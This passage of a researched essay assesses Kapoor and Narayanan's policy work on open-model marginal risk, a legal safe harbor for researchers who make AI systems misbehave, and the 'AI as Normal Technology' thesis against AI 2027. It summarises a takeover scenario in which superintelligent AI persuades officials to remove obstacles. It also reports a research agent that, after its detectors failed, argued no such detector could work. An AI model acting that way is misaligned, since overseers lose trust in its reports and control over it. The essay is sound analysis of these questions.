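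Some of those comments may be a result of the paper. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security credited Kapoor. Employees of Meta, GitHub and the Center for Democracy and Technology were among the paper's authors, who wrote in a personal capacity. They may have taken the idea back to their employers, or people who already agreed may have come together to write the paper. Either way, the 17 comments are not all independent. Meta also had a commercial reason to favor a test that made restrictions harder to justify, because it released open models.

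The recommendation also preserved the status quo, since companies were already free to publish their model weights. NTIA described its approach as following longstanding US policy in favor of wide access to digital technology, and it might well have made the same recommendation without the paper on marginal risk. The case for influence would be much stronger if NTIA had called for restrictions and then dropped the idea after reading the paper. The report was only advice to the president, and President Trump revoked the order that called for it in January 2025.

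### Objections to the approach

A regulator who looks only at marginal risk could approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one. If each of ten successive models makes some kind of attack 10% more common, every release looks minor compared with the last, but the attacks end up about 2.6 times as common as at the start. NTIA's third condition has this problem because it compares future models with those already released. NTIA partly saw the danger and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

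Kapoor and colleagues have a partial answer, since they allow comparisons with older technology as well as with other AI models. An analyst who always compares new models with the web search of 2022 would notice the total increase. But Kapoor and colleagues don't require a fixed starting point, and a company that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to choose one that favors its model.

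Another objection is that if critics must show added harm before a government acts, the proof may arrive only after a release that nobody can undo. NTIA admitted that evidence for restrictions "might arise only after" the models were out. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their method does not cover dangers nobody has thought of yet, and say it is not a complete guide to whether to release a model. They also left out scenarios in which AI takes control from people, which they called speculative. These limits are reasonable for a paper about misuse, but because of them, a finding of low marginal risk can't settle the argument with people whose main fear is a loss of control.

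The approach is still in use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends comparing open models with existing tools and closed models, and giving the closest scrutiny to any open model that is more capable than the best closed ones. It also says that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically, and that a comparison made on the day of release can't establish how much harm will follow, because users may later modify the model in ways that weaken its protections. As a remedy, it proposes deciding in advance what will trigger further evaluation.

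Kapoor and colleagues had made the first complaint themselves in 2024, so little seems to have improved on that point. The second is a more serious criticism of their work, but it does not invalidate it. They expected risks and defenses to change as models improved, and listed easy modification among the distinctive features of open models, but they left others to decide when to repeat the analysis.

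### A safe harbor for researchers

Their campaign for a safe harbor was a more direct request for change. A safe harbor is a promise or rule that protects researchers who test AI systems for flaws in good faith. These researchers often have to make a system misbehave, which may break the company's terms of use and put them at risk of losing their accounts or facing legal action.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Kapoor, Narayanan and 20 co-authors proposed that AI companies offer such protection. More than 350 academics, researchers and members of civil society signed an open letter in support, and The Washington Post covered it. Kapoor and two colleagues also wrote a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, which held a congressional briefing on the proposal that July.

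The group also took the idea to the Copyright Office. US law forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, and researchers worried that getting around an AI model's safeguards might count as doing so. Kapoor, Narayanan and four colleagues supported a request for an exemption. In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, turned it down. The office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, and that an exemption would not remove them.

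The decision clearly rejected something they had asked for. Its reasoning helped their case in one way, because it pointed to the companies' rules, which the open letter had targeted.

Narayanan and Kapoor's testimony in New Jersey concerned Assembly Resolution 158. Such a resolution expresses the opinion of one chamber and has no legal force, so passing it could only have put public pressure on AI companies.

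NTIA's report also cites the safe harbor paper, in an endnote to a sentence about the kinds of information that are useful for monitoring risk, such as the results of safety tests. That sentence does not endorse a safe harbor, so the citation is weak evidence that officials took notice of the campaign.

The number of signatures shows that many researchers wanted protection. The effect on policy depends on whether companies changed their terms and then kept their word when a researcher embarrassed them. Kapoor and his colleagues evidently thought more was needed, because in 2025 they published a Stanford policy brief called "Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research". They have since turned to what happens after someone finds a flaw. Kapoor lists a 2026 paper on FLARE-AI, a project to let different organizations exchange reports of AI flaws.

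### AI as Normal Technology

Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" appeared in April 2025, nine months after the NTIA report. Kapoor discussed it in Washington the next month, in a talk at the American Enterprise Institute and on a panel at RAND, two think tanks that aim their work partly at policymakers. He was also on a Department of Defense panel about AI and national security.

These events brought him close to policymakers, but they are further examples of advice. Any influence from the essay will also be harder to trace than that of the work on open models. "Marginal risk" was a specific test with a recognizable name, which officials could adopt and attribute. Many officials could hold the essay's broader view, that AI will change society gradually, without having read it.

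## Are they still AI skeptics, and how well has their case held up?

Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not AI skeptics. Their subject has changed since *AI Snake Oil*, in which they judged whether existing products did what their sellers claimed. In "AI as Normal Technology" they look years ahead and accept that AI will transform society, but doubt that it will do so quickly or escape human control. Events up to December 2026 fit their account of slow change in workplaces much better than they fit some of their expectations about what AI would be able to do.

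### The argument

The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology* on April 15, 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. They use it to reject the idea of AI as something "akin to a separate species". The argument has five steps:

1. A new capability does not change society by itself. Someone has to build a product with it, people have to learn to use the product, and organizations and laws often have to change.
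2. Benefits and harms therefore arise when people deploy AI, rather than when a lab develops it.
3. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, is slow, so the largest effects will take decades.
4. Many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, and a better system can't remove them.
5. Governments should therefore build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb and respond to harm, and avoid drastic measures designed to stop a superintelligence.

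Much of their evidence is about how slowly AI spreads in fields where mistakes can do serious harm. They had reviewed about 50 uses of predictive AI, such as estimating the risk of crime or child abuse, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute the delay largely to safety, because testers can't anticipate every situation in which a complex model will be used. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. They also point to limits outside the technology, such as the need to test drugs on people however good the software that designed them.

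Their case on safety is mostly separate from their economic argument. They think people can keep control of AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of training AI to act on human values. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they also oppose relying on nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands, because it depends on a single chokepoint. They acknowledge there that many readers accept their economics but not their views on safety. Those readers' position is reasonable. Slow diffusion offers little protection against misuse, since a criminal can use a capable model without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganize.

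### A new name for the newsletter

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, wrote that their essay "AI as Normal Technology" "quickly became the most influential thing either of us had ever done". They gave this as their reason for renaming their newsletter in September 2025 and writing less about present-day products. They also planned to turn the essay into a book for publication in 2027.

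In the month before the guide came out, three New York Times opinion pieces discussed the essay in depth, and one of the writers was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Narayanan and Kapoor attributed some of the attention to luck. The essay appeared two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people, so journalists had two opposed forecasts to compare. Ezra Klein presented them as "two different visions of how these next years will unfold", according to *Understanding AI as a social technology*.

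Interest in the thesis rose again in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor told its new supporters that they may have misunderstood it. The thesis predicts slow effects even if capabilities improve rapidly, so neither a weak product nor a breakthrough should affect the case for it.

They also admitted some mistakes in the guide. They had dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but now thought it had a real cause. People once had years to get used to a technology as prices fell, but a new chatbot feature reaches everyone at once, and they all have to decide whether to use it. They still denied that this amounted to rapid diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day.

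### The keynote and STABL

"We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. He said that no milestone in a company's lab would suddenly put everyone out of work, but jobs would become radically different. He advised his audience of AI researchers to build skills that complement AI. He said many in Silicon Valley had chosen instead to try to get rich before their skills lost their value.

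He also said people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, though he wasn't "particularly losing sleep over it". In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor had said they rarely discussed the subject because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. By November 2026, measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement was first on their new organization's research agenda.

That organization is STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a nonprofit they founded with Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of their paper on open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say they "expect AI capabilities to continue improving quickly". They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from disruption. In medicine, for example, they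 agree that slow clinical trials would hold back AI-designed drugs, but they want to ask how regulators could speed them up.

Narayanan and Kapoor are still skeptical of predictive AI products, rapid social change and runaway superintelligence, but they no longer put much emphasis on the possibility that AI progress will stall.

### Critics who say AI is not normal

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the boldest determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions.

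Narayanan and Kapoor read the medical evidence differently in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The figures differ so much partly because "using AI" can mean anything from asking one question to relying on it daily, so a headline percentage can't show how fast AI is spreading.

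*AI 2027* makes a better argument about the AI companies. These companies are lightly regulated, skilled with their own tools and can use a new model the day it is ready. If AI speeds up their research enough, they could reach superintelligence before the rest of the economy has adapted, and then use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that improving a system's design cannot remove limits outside it. This only partly answers the objection, because a system that could persuade officials would be influencing those limits. But the objection assumes a level of ability that nobody has demonstrated. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

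In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the AI 2027 team in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The two teams agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if someone developed and deployed such a system within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

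That commitment matters because some readers think the thesis is too obvious to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "almost tautological" to anyone who shares their view of how technology affects society. In his World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answers the question of what will happen to labor with "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same", which almost any outcome could fit. The general point that inventions take time to spread is close to a truism, but most of the serious disagreement is about the more specific prediction that AI will take decades to transform the economy.

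The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the debate depends on whether AI can eventually do everything better than people. Earlier machines destroyed some jobs and created others, but such an AI could do the new jobs too. The argument also assumes that AI will get every job it does better. Law, politics and professional rules could prevent that, and Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize these external limits. They also make a bold forecast of their own, that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

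### A critic who objects to "normal"

On November 23, 2026, the education technology writer Audrey Watters attacked the essay from the opposite direction in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026). She asked what had changed between "snake oil" and "normal", since in her view AI still did not work as advertised. She argued that people can refuse a technology, but that calling it normal makes its spread look like inevitable progress and hides the companies and governments that choose it and benefit from it.

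Watters allowed that hers might be "a very ungenerous reading", and it was ungenerous in one respect. She took "normal" to mean mundane, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly deny. Like her, they reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and they wrote in the guide that "AI as Technology" would be a better title in an ideal world. But she identified a real change in their work. The book gave schools and employers reasons to reject particular products, while the later writing is mainly about helping society adapt to AI. The STABL founders also criticize people for whom preserving the status quo becomes "a goal unto itself", though they published that two weeks before Watters spoke and were not replying to her.

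### Old claims and new results

In June 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is, roughly, AI that can do any valuable job as well as a person. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. They said developers might have a lot of scaling left or might "already be done". They also leaned toward the view that language models could do little beyond the tasks in their training data.

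For a while, events seemed to favor them. Late in 2024, news reports said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor recounted these reports but, to their credit, did not treat them as proof that progress had stopped.

The results of 2026 look very different. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote about largely automated research that produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July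 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude.

These results count heavily against the suggestion that language models can do little beyond their training data, since no training data contained a solution to an open problem. They do not refute the sentence about scaling alone, because developers have also changed how they train models and organize them into teams of agents. Narayanan and Kapoor were partly right about where progress would come. They had named programming as a field in which AI might improve by practicing on its own output, and computers can check both code and formal proofs automatically.

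The mathematics is also a problem for the joint statement of November 2025, in which both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still "not be able to independently discover new science". If mathematics counts as science, that forecast was in serious doubt within a year. The word "independently" offers a limited defense, because people chose the problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The *AI 2027* team signed the same forecast, so skeptics were not alone in making it.

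In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, according to AFP (October 2026) in "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future". In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professionals and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson (December 2026) in "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results". The professionals had led by about 20 points per question in spring 2025. A tie with a professional team is consistent with the prediction, but the professionals no longer have the lead that made it look safe.

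None of this bears much on the book's central claim, that some AI "does not and cannot work as advertised", because the book mainly criticized predictive AI. Solving an equation or rewriting a program doesn't show that software can identify a good employee from a short video, and forecasting an election is a different task from forecasting one person's life. Finding out whether the hiring and policing tools work would require testing them directly.

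Surveys of workers and businesses provide evidence about the speed of social change. Gallup's "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit from AI was flat at 37%.

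The employee and business figures measure adoption, and the McKinsey figure roughly measures economic effect. Together they support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI can improve dramatically while most organizations change slowly. They can't confirm a forecast about decades, because the essay is less than two years old. Averages also hide the industries where AI is spreading fastest. The share of businesses using AI is above 60% in computing and publishing, and Sumner's 11-day project shows how quickly work can change when one engineer can test the result and few outside rules apply. The surveys are even less useful for judging catastrophic risk, since the danger that *AI 2027* describes would begin inside a handful of AI companies.

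### Can AI do AI research?

Narayanan and Kapoor have started to test that danger directly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was whether changes to a language model's internal parameters could control its "personality". The other was how to detect when a model that analyzes tables of data has become less accurate.

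Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault without help, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. Their scientific judgment was much worse. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few detectors that failed, then argued that no detector of the kind requested could work. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half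 of their credit unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. But the study covered only two questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. One member of the core research team who helped review the agents' work was also an author on one of the original papers. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

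Narayanan and Kapoor also have a stake in the answer, since agents that could do such research would weaken their best-known argument. They disclose in the study that members of the core team are known for thinking runaway superintelligence unlikely. They recruited collaborators with other views and released reviews and logs, although they withheld some material because one of the original papers was still private. One funder was Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose spending on extinction risk Kapoor had criticized in 2023, so not all the money came from people who share his views. For later rounds, they want "adversarial collaborators" on the core team.

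If the result holds up, its importance depends on how much of AI research is open-ended. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argue that even a hundredfold speedup of the parts AI does well would bring only a small overall gain if other bottlenecks remained. If AI made half the work 100 times faster, the whole project would go almost twice as fast. But if it sped up 90% of the work that much, the project would go about nine times as fast, which is a large gain. Their study did not measure how much of the work AI can speed up.
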